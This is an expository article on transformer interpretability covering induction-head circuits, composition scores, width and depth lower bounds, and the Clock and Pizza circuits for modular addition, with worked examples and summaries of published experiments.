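
Query and key composition allow attention patterns that no first-layer head can produce. Let $W_{QK}$ stand for $W_Q^T W_K$, $e_i$ for the token embedding at position *i*, and $h_i$ for what first-layer head *h* writes there. The attention score that a second-layer head at position *i* gives to position *j* is then

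$$\Big(e_i + \sum_h h_i\Big)^T W_{QK} \Big(e_j + \sum_h h_j\Big)$$

With 12 first-layer heads, this multiplies out to 169 terms. A one-layer model has only the first, $e_i^T W_{QK}\, e_j$, which depends only on the two tokens being compared (leaving position aside). The other 168 let the score also depend on tokens that the first layer attended to.

### Continuing a repeated name

Suppose that a text begins "Ada Lovelace wrote notes" and later comes to "Ada" again, and that each word is one token. A model with an induction circuit predicts "Lovelace", even if the name never occurred in its training data. The circuit works in three steps:

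1. A head in the first layer attends from every token to the one before it and writes that token's identity into the stream, in different dimensions from the current token's own embedding. The stream at "Lovelace" now also records that "Ada" came just before.
2. At the second "Ada", a head in the second layer computes its query from the current token. Its keys come from the records of preceding tokens. The query therefore matches the key at "Lovelace", and the head attends there.
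3. The same head's OV circuit copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "Lovelace".

Elhage and colleagues call the first of these a previous-token head and the second an induction head. One of the 169 terms does the matching. If *p* is the previous-token head and attends perfectly, the term is

$$e_i^T\, W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{p}\, e_{j-1}$$

which is large when the token at *i* is the same as the token before *j*. Without composition, a head's score for "Lovelace" would be the same whichever word came before it. A one-layer model could therefore complete such patterns in general only with an impractically wide stream, as the next section explains.

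The induction circuit requires the residual stream to hold two token identities at the same position, the current token's and the preceding token's. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the stream has too few dimensions to give each token its own, even for one of these identities. The previous-token head also compresses the preceding token's identity into its head dimension, which is usually 64 or 128. The induction head therefore matches compressed representations, so tokens with similar representations can match each other.

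Some models produce the same behaviour with a different circuit. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of a circuit in GPT-2 that uses query composition. GPT-2's residual stream contains information about each token's position. An early head attends from the second "Ada" to the first and copies the first one's position. A later head shifts that position forward by one and attends there. Both circuits predict "Lovelace", so a test of behaviour alone cannot distinguish them.

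### Evidence from small models

Elhage and colleagues worked out the circuit in one two-layer attention-only model. To test whether its induction heads depended on familiar phrases, they fed it a random sequence of tokens from the vocabulary, repeated three times. Ordinary word statistics are useless on such text, but the heads still attended to the token that had followed the current token earlier in the text.

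The eigenvalues of the weights also fit the explanation. A copying head's OV table should have mostly positive eigenvalues, and so should the table for the matching term, since each token should match itself. Every induction head in the model was at the positive extreme on both measures. The researchers had originally picked out these heads for their strong key composition, but this doesn't make the matching result circular, because strong composition could just as well have produced negative eigenvalues. Nothing in the selection favoured a positive OV circuit either.

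Virtual heads needed a separate test, because they exist only in the expanded equation and cannot be switched off directly. Elhage and colleagues first recorded all attention patterns in a normal run, and kept them fixed in every later run:

- In the first of these runs, they saved each head's output but kept it out of the stream, which left only the direct path.
- In the second, they put the saved outputs into the stream in place of the heads' new ones. These outputs came from token embeddings alone, so this run added the effects of single heads but no virtual heads.
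- Repeating the step with the outputs from the second run added the virtual heads.

The last step improved the model's predictions only slightly, while individual second-layer heads contributed a good deal. Fixing the attention patterns preserves the effects of query and key composition, so the test shows only that value composition mattered little in this model.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested the account more directly in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. In similar models, Scherlis replaced a head's attention scores with an idealised rule and measured how much of the head's benefit remained. Always attending to the previous token preserved 99% of the previous-token head's benefit. For the induction head, a rule that allowed only exact matches (with the first token as a default) preserved about 65%, and also matching on two preceding tokens added another 10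 percentage points. The three-step description, which involves matching on one preceding token, leaves out about a third of the induction head's benefit, even in models this small.

### The composition score and its correction

To find out which heads compose, Elhage and colleagues compared the product of two heads' matrices with the matrices themselves. For key composition, the score is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F\, \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}$$

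where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score for query composition uses the transpose of $W_{QK}^{h_2}$, and the score for value composition uses $W_{OV}^{h_2}$. If one head writes in a single direction and the other reads in a single direction, the score is the absolute cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. Even unrelated matrices overlap a little, so the researchers subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shapes.

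Their original diagram showed key composition between a single first-layer head and several second-layer heads, and almost nothing else. It was wrong because of a bug in their software. To save time, the code changed the order of the matrices in the product. This is safe for eigenvalues and for the sum of the diagonal, but not for the Frobenius norm. With

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

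*AB* is zero, but *BA* equals *A* and has a norm of 1. The faulty code in effect measured whether an induction head's query used the subspace that the previous-token head had moved data into. Induction circuits have this property, so they stood out, and the code filtered out most other composition.

The corrected diagram still shows strong key composition with the previous-token head. It also shows that two of the induction heads rely on another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens. The model therefore contains more composition than the paper first reported, and some of its induction circuits use more than the minimum of two heads. The bug affected no other diagram, so the random-token, eigenvalue and ablation results still hold.

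### How width changes the score

The random baseline depends on the width of the residual stream, and a short derivation shows how. Any matrix can be broken down into perpendicular directions that it reads from, perpendicular directions that it writes to, and a strength for each pair. Let the second-layer matrix read from unit directions $u_k$ with strengths $a_k$, and let the first-layer matrix write to unit directions $w_l$ with strengths $b_l$. The squared norm of their product is

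$$\sum_{k,l} a_k^2\, b_l^2\, (u_k \cdot w_l)^2$$

The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, so in a random direction each averages $1/d_{\text{model}}$. The same goes for the squared dot product of two randomly oriented unit vectors. The expected value of the sum is therefore $\sum_k a_k^2 \sum_l b_l^2 / d_{\text{model}}$. The two remaining sums are the squared norms in the denominator of the score, so they cancel and leave

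$$\mathbb{E}\,[\text{score}^2] = \frac{1}{d_{\text{model}}}$$

The baseline is roughly the square root of this, whatever the head dimension. For the two model shapes that Elhage and colleagues used, the numbers are:

| | 12 heads of dimension 64 | 32 heads of dimension 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 768 | 4,096 |
| Baseline score | 0.036 | 0.016 |
| Score if two heads overlap completely | 0.125 | 0.088 |
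| Accidental overlap between two heads, as a share of complete overlap | 1/12 | 1/32 |
| The same, summed over all other heads in a layer | 11/12 | 31/32 |

The third row assumes that each head uses all its dimensions with equal strength, so the score for complete overlap is $1/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. The last two rows use squared scores.

Two randomly placed heads overlap less in a wider stream, but a wider model also has more heads. In the standard design, the number of heads times the head dimension equals the width, so one head's accidental overlaps with a whole layer add up to about the same total at any width. Suppose an induction head reads everything that the previous-token head writes, and the other first-layer heads write equally strong outputs into random subspaces. The induction head then picks up nearly as much from the other heads combined as from the previous-token head, in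 both the narrower and the wider model. Widening the stream would reduce this total only if the number of heads times their dimension grew more slowly than the width.

Training can align two heads' subspaces or keep them apart at any width, so none of this shows that heads in wider trained models interact less. Elhage and colleagues remarked that most heads composed much less than random matrices would, but this accompanied the faulty diagram, so it is weak evidence that training keeps heads' subspaces apart.

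Subtracting the baseline can create an apparent effect of width. A raw score of 0.05 is 0.014 above the baseline at width 768 and 0.034 above it at width 4,096, so the wider model appears to have more than twice as much composition. The score also doesn't account for how strongly a head's output varies on real text or whether the other head ever uses it. To compare how much heads interact at two widths, researchers would have to ablate the connections between heads in both models and measure the effect on predictions.

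### Induction heads in larger models

Olsson and colleagues tested 34 models for induction heads using repeated random tokens. Induction heads formed abruptly in every model with more than one layer. In the larger models, they formed between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, at the same time as a visible bump in the loss curve and a sharp rise in in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text. The researchers measured this ability by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. The difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 units of loss and ended up nearly the same in models of all sizes. The new heads could also make some predictions worse, such as the first mention of "Mrs Potter" after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley".

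The models came in two main series. The small models all had a width of 768 and between one and six layers. The larger ones ranged from 13 million parameters, with 4 layers and a width of 512, to 13 billion, with 40 layers and a width of 5,120, and their width was always 128 times the number of layers. The results show that induction heads form across a tenfold range of widths, but they don't show how width affects them, because neither series varied width alone.

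Olsson and colleagues tested the exception for one-layer models by letting each head mix a token's key with the key of the token before it, which does the job of a previous-token head. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning.

Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads provide most in-context learning in models of all sizes. In small attention-only models, ablating these heads removed almost all in-context learning. They did not ablate heads in large models, and relied instead on the timing and on examples such as a head in the 13-billion-parameter model that copied random tokens but also matched words across English, French and German. They called this evidence correlational.

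Later work supports part of the proposal. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, ablated heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning as accuracy on tasks demonstrated by ten examples in the prompt. This accuracy depended mainly on function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples demonstrate. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads reduced accuracy no more than ablating random heads, as long as the top function-vector heads were kept. In the smallest model, the two types mattered about equally. On the older measure, which compares losses at two positions, induction heads mattered more in models above 345 million parameters, so much of the disagreement comes from how the two papers define in-context learning. Consistent with this, *How Depth Growth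 and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found that the harm from ablating function-vector heads levelled off early in a text, while the harm from ablating induction heads kept growing at later positions.

Yin and Steinhardt saw many induction heads turn into function-vector heads during training, but none do the reverse. Counting induction heads only at the end of training can therefore miss some that formed earlier.

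Copying can also depend on MLP layers. According to *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), the best induction head in each of eight small models put between 87% and 98% of its attention where an induction head should, against about 1% for a random head. But ablating the MLP layer next to that head harmed copying at least as much as ablating the head. In Pythia-70M, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP layer and by 1.41 without the head.

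The timing of induction heads seems to depend on the training set-up rather than on model size. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for the number of training tokens *N* at which they appear:

$$N = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

*B* is the number of sequences in each training batch and *C* is their length in tokens. With sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million training tokens for batches of 16 and about 400 million for batches of 512. Its predictions correlated at 0.986 with the observed values in models of 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and adding model size did not significantly improve the fit. These models differed in both depth and width, so opposite effects of the two could in principle have cancelled out.

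Learning the circuit may also involve adjusting very few quantities. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in a simplified transformer on a minimal task, the model's parameters stay within a 19-dimensional subspace throughout training. In the paper's experiments, only three of those dimensions accounted for the induction head.

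### Four circuits for one task

An induction circuit is only one way to use earlier text. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on a task with several good solutions and traced which circuit each model used. Each sequence came from one of *K* ten-state Markov chains, which were fixed before training. In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the current one. A model could predict the next state either by gathering statistics from the sequence or by working out which chain had produced it and recalling that chain's probabilities.

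The models had a width of 64, with one attention head and one MLP layer in each layer. Gibson and colleagues divided this network into 23 edges: two into the first head's queries and keys, two into the first MLP layer, six into the second head's queries and keys, six into the second MLP layer, and seven into the final readout. They replaced the signal on one edge at a time with its average, measured how much the predictions changed, and kept the edges that mattered most. They then ablated all the other edges at once and adjusted the result by adding or removing single edges. This gave four sparse circuits:

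| What the model does | How the circuit does it |
|---|---|
| Predicts states by how often they have occurred | The first head averages over the sequence, and the first MLP layer turns the average into a prediction |
| Predicts what has followed the current state before | An induction circuit, with most signals passing through the first MLP layer |
| Identifies the chain from how often states occur | The first head averages, and both MLP layers recall the chain's probabilities |
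| Identifies the chain from pairs of neighbouring states | The first head and first MLP layer encode each pair, the second head averages the pairs, and the second MLP layer recalls the chain's probabilities |

The average in the last circuit acts as a label for the chain. Replacing it with the average from another chain's sequence made the model predict according to that other chain. To work well with 64 or 128 chains, however, this form of recall needed many more edges than the small circuit had.

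The number of chains and the length of training determined which circuit appeared. All models began by counting states. With fewer than about 94 chains, they then memorised the chains. With more, they abruptly formed an induction circuit, but replaced it with memorisation if training continued long enough. Gibson and colleagues estimated by extrapolation that the induction circuit would be permanent above about 7,000 chains.

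The lower threshold depends on which circuit improves first, because that circuit takes over the predictions and weakens the training signal for the other. Slowing the learning of previous-token attention to a tenth of its normal rate roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorisation by giving the model each chain's identity raised the threshold about tenfold. At 94 chains, some models formed an induction circuit and others never did, although they differed only in their random starting weights. Width therefore cannot explain which circuit these models formed.

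The upper threshold appears to depend on capacity. In a simplified model of the memorising circuit, the number of chains it could handle grew roughly exponentially with the dimension of the label, up to about 100 dimensions. Removing one hidden layer from the recall MLP reduced the number of chains about tenfold.

Gibson and colleagues also varied the width of a full transformer whose second head they had forced to attend equally to every position, which rules out an induction circuit. Once the width exceeded about 100, the model could still learn to predict chains it had never seen. It had to use an average over the whole sequence, which needs about 100 dimensions to record how often each of the ten states follows each of the others. An induction head can predict new chains in a stream of width 64, because it retrieves only the ten frequencies that apply to the current state.

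## Tasks that a transformer cannot do below a certain width

In experiments by Gibson and colleagues, a transformer without an induction head learned to predict new Markov chains only when its width was above about 100. Training runs can suggest such a threshold, but only a proof can rule out a narrower model succeeding with weights that training didn't find. One such proof shows why the induction circuit normally needs two layers.

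### The limit on one-layer induction

*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) defines a task in which a model reads a sequence of *n* tokens. At each position, the model has to output the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a blank symbol if the current token has not appeared before.

Suppose that a one-layer transformer with *h* attention heads, a residual stream of width *m* and *p* bits of precision solves this task on all sequences of length *n* over a three-symbol alphabet. The theorem states that

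$$hmp = \Omega(n)$$

which means that, for long sequences, the product is at least some fixed fraction of *n*. The precision *p* is the number of bits that the model needs for each number it computes. The queries, keys and values can be any functions of a token and its position, and the final step can be any function of the stream vector. An MLP layer after the attention heads therefore doesn't help, however large it is.

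The proof turns the model into a strategy for a communication game called INDEX:

1. Alice holds *k* bits. Bob holds a number between 1 and *k*, and has to name Alice's bit at that place. Alice can send Bob one message, and Bob cannot send her anything. She needs at least *k* bits, because a shorter message would have to be the same for two different strings, and Bob would then get a bit wrong where they differ.
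2. Alice and Bob write a sequence together. Alice's bits take every second place, and Bob puts a token before each of them: "?" before the bit he wants and 0 before the others. The sequence ends with another "?", so its length is *n* = 2*k* + 1. If Alice holds 0, 1, 1 and Bob wants the second bit, the sequence is "0 0 ? 1 0 1 ?". The correct output at the final "?" is 1, which is the bit Bob wants.
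3. At the final "?", each head computes a weighted average of value vectors. In a one-layer model, the weight and value of each of Alice's tokens depend only on that token, its position and the final "?", which she knows. She can therefore combine her tokens' contributions without knowing Bob's. For each head, she sends their average value (*m* numbers) and the logarithm of their total weight (one number). Bob adds the contributions of his own tokens and obtains the head's output.
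4. This takes at most *Cmp* bits per head, where *C* is a constant that allows for rounding, and *Chmp* bits for all heads. Since Alice needs at least *k* bits,

$$hmp \ge \frac{k}{C} = \frac{n-1}{2C}$$

The limit does not apply to a two-layer model because the third step of the argument fails. The previous-token head in the first layer copies Bob's tokens into the stream at Alice's positions, so Alice can no longer compute her share of the second layer alone. The game would be easy if Bob could speak first, because he could send his number in about log₂ *k* bits and Alice could answer with one. Similarly, the induction head finds the one matching position and retrieves a single token, so it doesn't need a summary of the whole sequence. Two layers therefore need only a constant number of heads, a constant width and a precision that grows with log *n*, if the alphabet has at most *n* symbols.

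The proof also doesn't apply to Olsson and colleagues' modified one-layer models, which mixed each token's key with the previous token's key. In those models, the keys at Alice's positions depend on Bob's tokens.

### The bound for 100,001 tokens

Sanford and colleagues do not specify *C*, but their rounding scheme suggests a value of about 4, since it uses 3*p* bits for the fractional part of each number and *p* for the rest. With 100,001 tokens, Alice holds 50,000 bits. At 16 bits of precision, the number of heads times the width must then be at least 50,000 / (4 × 16), or about 780. This is a weak requirement, since the product is 9,216 for GPT-2 small, which has 12 heads and a width of 768.

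Two changes make the estimate more realistic for language models. First, the heads in a layer normally split the width between them, so the same argument sets a minimum for the width itself, however many heads share it. Second, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each of Alice's tokens can carry 15.6 bits rather than one. With both changes, the minimum width for an input of 100,001 tokens rises to about 12,200, almost exactly the width of GPT-3. An input of a million tokens would require ten times that width.

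Even this assumes that the model packs information perfectly. A simpler one-layer solution gives each position its own dimension, gathers the whole text at the last position and searches it in the final step. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) point out that a model as wide as its text is long could compute any function this way. For 100,001 tokens, the model would be about eight times as wide as GPT-3.

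For short texts, the bound rules out only very narrow models. With 1,025 tokens, the same calculation gives a minimum width of about 125, so the bound does not explain why one-layer attention-only models of width 768 fail at induction. They fail because they lack composition and because their linear unembedding cannot search through the information the heads have gathered.

The theorem also requires the right answer on every sequence, including strings of unrelated tokens that no model could compress. Ordinary text is much more predictable, and a language model loses little by missing an occasional repetition. A one-layer model might therefore copy well enough on ordinary text at a width too small for perfect induction. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes relating such worst-case results to real trained models as a central challenge for the field.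 It also mentions that theorists sometimes call the whole product *hmp* the "width", so a theorem about "width" may limit heads or precision as much as the residual stream.

### Larger tasks and more layers

The same argument gives a stronger limit for searching a graph. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, interpret *hmp* as the number of bits one attention layer can deliver to one position. Their prompt lists a graph's edges as pairs of nodes and ends with a node's name, and the model has to find where that node's edge leads. A graph with *N* nodes can have about *N*² edges, so one layer has to deliver a number of bits proportional to *N*².

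A two-layer transformer can carry out a full depth-first search, which follows edges until it reaches a dead end and then backtracks, with *hmp* growing only as *N* log *N*. As in induction, the first layer copies the preceding token. *hmp* can't be much smaller, because the model has to represent which nodes it has visited, and there are 2^*N* possible sets. Ma and Sojoudi stress that the second layer reduces the width needed, but not the number of parameters or the running time. They also prove that training finds the two-layer solution if the training data are suitably curated, whereas the proof by Sanford and colleagues covers only what a model can express.

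Chen and colleagues proved that any transformer with a fixed number of layers *L* needs a width that grows polynomially with the length of the text to apply *L* functions in sequence, according to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory on language models. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) explains that their proof replaces the two-player game with one in which *L* + 2 players send messages of length proportional to *hmp*.

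### Trading width for depth in the multi-hop task

The paper on logarithmic depth also introduces a task that repeats the induction step several times. In "b a e b c a b e b d e a", the previous "a" is followed by "b", so one hop from the final "a" gives "b". The last "b" before that one is followed by "c", so two hops give "c".

A transformer can make *k* hops with ⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2 layers, one head per layer and a constant width. The second layer makes one hop, and each later layer doubles the number of hops. For example, once every position stores where two hops lead, a head can look there to find where the next two lead. Under a standard conjecture about parallel computation, the number of layers must grow with log *k* in any model whose width times its number of heads stays well below *k*.

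Sanford and colleagues trained models with two to six layers on up to 16 hops, using random sequences of 100 tokens from a four-letter alphabet. The results for models with 4 heads and a width of 128 closely matched the formula. Two layers were enough for one hop but left an error of at least 10% on longer chains, four layers were enough for up to 4 hops, and six were enough for up to 16.

Doubling both the number of heads, to 8, and the width, to 256, helped about as much as adding one layer, but it took far more parameters. The wider five-layer model has 3.98 million parameters, while the narrower six-layer model has 1.21 million. The head dimension was 32 in both series, so it cannot explain the gain. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of greater width from that of more heads.

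The extra width may have allowed a different method rather than faster hopping. In the narrower six-layer model, attention patterns matched the doubling construction, with heads that attended to the previous token and to positions one, two and eight hops away. The narrower four-layer model had no clear heads like these after its second layer when given 16 hops, but it still beat random guessing. Sanford and colleagues suggest that such models store many of the preceding tokens and use the MLP layers to compute the answer. This is plausible because even the narrower residual stream has more dimensions than the text has tokens, and hops rarely reach far back when the alphabet is small. They published attention patterns only for the narrower models, so it is unclear what method the wider ones used.

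These models were also much wider than the construction requires. Sanford and colleagues used the extra width to make training easier and faster, so a model with a stream wide enough to hold a circuit may still be too narrow to learn that circuit easily.

### Critical widths for counting cycles

*Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks* (Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) measured how the width a trained model needs grows with input size. The models counted 4-cycles (rings of four connected nodes) in random graphs where each pair of nodes had a 10% chance of an edge. Each token represented one node and listed its connections to all *n* nodes as zeros and ones.

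The models had one layer, two heads and widths from 100 to 800 in steps of 100. The graphs had 50 to 400 nodes in steps of 50. For each combination, the researchers tried several training settings and kept the best result. They defined the critical width as the width at which a model still failed to fit the data, with its training loss levelling off above 0.05. The critical width grew roughly linearly with the number of nodes.

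Yehudai and colleagues prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can count any four-node pattern if its width is proportional to *n*^1.75. Between 50 and 400 nodes, that width would grow 38-fold, compared with 8-fold for linear growth. The linear result is compatible with the theorem, because the theorem gives a width that is sufficient for every graph, and random graphs may need less.

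The linear growth in critical width has at least two possible explanations. One is the input format, because a list of *n* zeros and ones has to fit into the stream, and a longer list needs more room. For the related task of finding two nodes with edges in both directions, Yehudai and colleagues prove that the product of width, heads, layers and precision must grow at least linearly with *n* when the input has this format. The other is the number of neighbours per node. Yehudai and colleagues also prove that a width proportional to *d* log *n* is enough if no node has more than *d* neighbours, but in the 4-cycle experiment the average node had about *n*/10 neighbours, which grows with *n*. The real limit might also have been the head dimension, which was always half the width because there were two heads.

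Since these are training results, the critical widths combine what a model can express with what training can find.

On some tasks, a shallow, wide transformer does about as well as a deep, narrow one with the same number of parameters. In another experiment, Yehudai and colleagues trained five models with about 100,000 parameters each, ranging from one layer of width 125 to ten layers of width 40. All five were about equally accurate at deciding whether a graph of 100 nodes was connected, and the shallow, wide ones trained and ran faster. In the multi-hop task, by contrast, adding a layer took far fewer parameters than the equivalent increase in width.

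Extra width can also make a different algorithm possible. A model much narrower than *n* needs a depth that grows with log *n* to tell a single ring of *n* nodes from two rings of half the size, again assuming the conjecture about parallel computation. Once the width is proportional to *n*, two layers are enough, because the attention heads collect all the edges in one token and the MLP layer determines from them whether there are one or two rings.

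### Three induction circuits in one model

A model can also have room for several circuits that perform the same task. Induction needs two heads in different layers, so a three-layer model with one head per layer can use layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) made such a model wide enough for all three circuits.

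The embeddings of tokens and positions use 32 dimensions. The first head copies what it reads into 32 new dimensions, which brings the total to 64. The second head copies from all 64 into another 64, and the third copies from all 128 into another 128. The residual stream therefore needs 32 × 2³ = 256 dimensions. Each of the eight possible paths through the heads (any combination of the three, or none) has its own block of 32 dimensions, so none of the three circuits has to share dimensions with another path.

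A transformer with *L* layers of *H* heads needs a width of 32 × (1 + *H*)^*L* to give every possible path its own subspace. For GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, that is about 750 trillion dimensions, compared with its actual 768. Large models are therefore too narrow to do this, although they may not need most of the paths.

Each training sequence consisted of four pairs of tokens followed by the first token of one of the pairs, and the model had to supply the second. The tokens' embeddings changed throughout training, so the model could not memorise the pairs. Musat and colleagues fixed the value and output weights to keep the subspaces separate. After every training step, they kept only the changes to seven quantities: two for attending to the previous token, three for matching tokens and two for reading out the answer.

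In several thousand runs, they varied the initial strength of two of the matching steps and started everything else at zero. One step lets layer 2 use what layer 1 recorded (1→2), and the other lets layer 3 use what layer 2 recorded (3 reads from 2, or 2→3). To identify the winner, they kept one circuit at a time and compared the losses. The initial strengths decided the result, but a circuit did not always win because its own parts started out strong:

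| Circuit | Matching step it uses | Initial strengths that favoured it |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 2 and 3 | 2→3 | Strong 2→3 |
| Layers 1 and 3 | 1→3 | Strong 1→2, which it does not use |
| Layers 1 and 2 | 1→2 | Strong 1→2 and strong 2→3 |

Musat and colleagues explain this by cooperation and competition between circuits. The two circuits that include layer 1 share its previous-token head, so progress on one helps the other. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 needs layer 2 to attend to the previous token, and it competes with both. If it starts out strong, it can hold back the circuit in layers 1 and 3, so that the circuit in layers 1 and 2 wins. The learning curves of 12 runs appear to fit this account. Small changes in initial strength could abruptly change which of the competing circuits won, but the transition between the two cooperating circuits was gradual.

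Every run used a width of 256, so width cannot explain which of the three circuits prevailed. That width was large enough for any of them. Repeating the runs at smaller widths would test whether limited space in the residual stream favours one circuit over the others.

The same paper describes two five-layer models of width 1,024, trained on two-hop induction without the restriction to a few quantities. These models also developed different circuits, one mainly in layers 1, 3 and 4 and the other in layers 1, 2 and 3. In the first model, the four essential connections alone reached an accuracy of only 59%. Including three more connections, which are not part of any standard account of induction, raised accuracy to 92%, close to the full model's 94%. Training produced these extra connections even though the residual stream was wide enough to keep every path separate.

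## Modular addition: two learned algorithms and the effect of width

An experiment on modular addition varied the width of the models, which the induction experiments by Musat and colleagues did not. It is the most direct test so far of whether width influences which of two circuits a model learns. Wider models needed a stronger contribution from attention before they switched from one circuit to the other. Researchers have since disputed whether the two circuits are really different.

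### Numbers on a circle

Modular addition finds the remainder after dividing *a* + *b* by a fixed number *p*, called the modulus. On a clock, *p* is 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, or 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). A model receives *a* and *b* as two tokens and must give the correct answer the highest logit of the *p* possible answers.

Small networks often solve the task by placing the numbers on circles. The embedding of *a* then contains the pair

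$$E_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

where *k* is a whole number called the frequency. With *k* = 1, the numbers go round the circle in order. With *p* = 59 and *k* = 17, adding 1 moves a number 17 places round the circle, so 0's neighbours are 7 and 52 rather than 1 and 58. Each circle takes up two dimensions of the residual stream, and a model usually has several circles with different frequencies.

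*Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) offers an explanation of why circles form. Separating the 97 possible answers as widely as possible would take 96 dimensions, but weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training, favors a flat circle. The paper argues that the output weights settle into a plane first, so the training signal that reaches the embeddings lies in the same plane, and weight decay removes whatever lies outside it.

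### The Clock algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer of width 128 adds numbers modulo 113. Its algorithm, which later papers call the Clock, has three steps:

1. The model embeds *a* and *b* on a circle.
2. It adds their angles, using the identities

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$
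$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\,\cos wb + \cos wa\,\sin wb$$

3. It compares the result with every possible answer *c*, which gives the logit

$$\cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc = \cos w(a+b-c)$$

The logit reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. For 10 + 3 on a clock face (*p* = 12 and *k* = 1), the angles are 300° and 90°, so the embeddings are (0.5, −0.866) and (0, 1). The angles add up to 390°, which is equivalent to 30°, the position of 1. The point there is (0.866, 0.5). The answer 1 gets a logit of 1, and its neighbours 12 and 2 each get 0.866.

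Adding the angles requires multiplying a number that depends on *a* by one that depends on *b*, which no linear layer can do. Attention can help, because a head multiplies each token's value vector by an attention weight that depends on the tokens. In the model that Nanda and colleagues studied, two of the four heads computed approximate products, and the MLP layer did the rest of the multiplication.

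A single circle barely separates the right answer from its neighbours. With *p* = 59, the right answer gets a logit of 1 and the nearest wrong answers get 0.994. Circles with other frequencies place different numbers next to the right answer, so adding their logits widens the gap. With frequencies 17, 3 and 44, the right answer gets a total of 3 and the highest-scoring wrong answer gets 1.94.

Nanda and colleagues' model used five frequencies, and a weighted sum of the five corresponding cosines explained 95% of the variance in its logits. Removing those frequencies from the logits made the model worse than chance, while keeping only those frequencies cut its loss by 70%.

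### The Pizza algorithm

If attention is constant, a head can only add the two tokens' values together. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a transformer with constant attention still learns modular addition, but with a different algorithm:

1. The model embeds *a* and *b* on a circle, as in the Clock.
2. It averages the two embeddings, which gives the midpoint between them:

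$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

3. It doubles the midpoint's angle, which gives

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\big(\cos w(a+b),\ \sin w(a+b)\big)$$

4. It compares the result with every possible answer *c*, which gives the logit

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre of the circle. The lines for different sums divide the disc into thin slices, which gives the algorithm its name. The factor in front of the midpoint can be negative, which moves the midpoint to the opposite side of the centre. Doubling the angle cancels this, because it turns the extra 180° into 360°.

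Absolute values are enough to double the angle without multiplication, since |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. An MLP layer can compute an absolute value with two neurons, one active for positive inputs and the other for negative ones. For 10 + 3, the midpoint is (0.25, 0.067), at an angle of 15°. The difference between the absolute values of its coordinates is 0.183. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45° gives 0.095. The point (0.183, 0.095) is at an angle of about 27°, and the nearest hour is 1, at 30°.

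Trained models double the angle more precisely than this. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found that each neuron responds most strongly to midpoints in one direction and raises the logits of answers at twice that angle. Adding up many such neurons, spread evenly round the circle, approximates the integral

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos w(a+b-c)$$

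where ReLU sets negative values to zero and φ sets the neuron's direction. In a model with 512 neurons, the sum differed from the integral by only 3% to 5%. More neurons allow a finer approximation, so this part of the Pizza circuit could benefit from a larger MLP layer.

### Nearly opposite points

The Pizza algorithm fails when *a* and *b* lie opposite each other. On a clock face, 9 + 3 should give 12 and 10 + 4 should give 2, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, which has no direction to double. For 10 + 3, the midpoint is close enough to the centre that every logit is only 26% as large as in the Clock. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two points are exactly opposite, but in the worst cases the logits still shrink to 2.7% of the Clock's.

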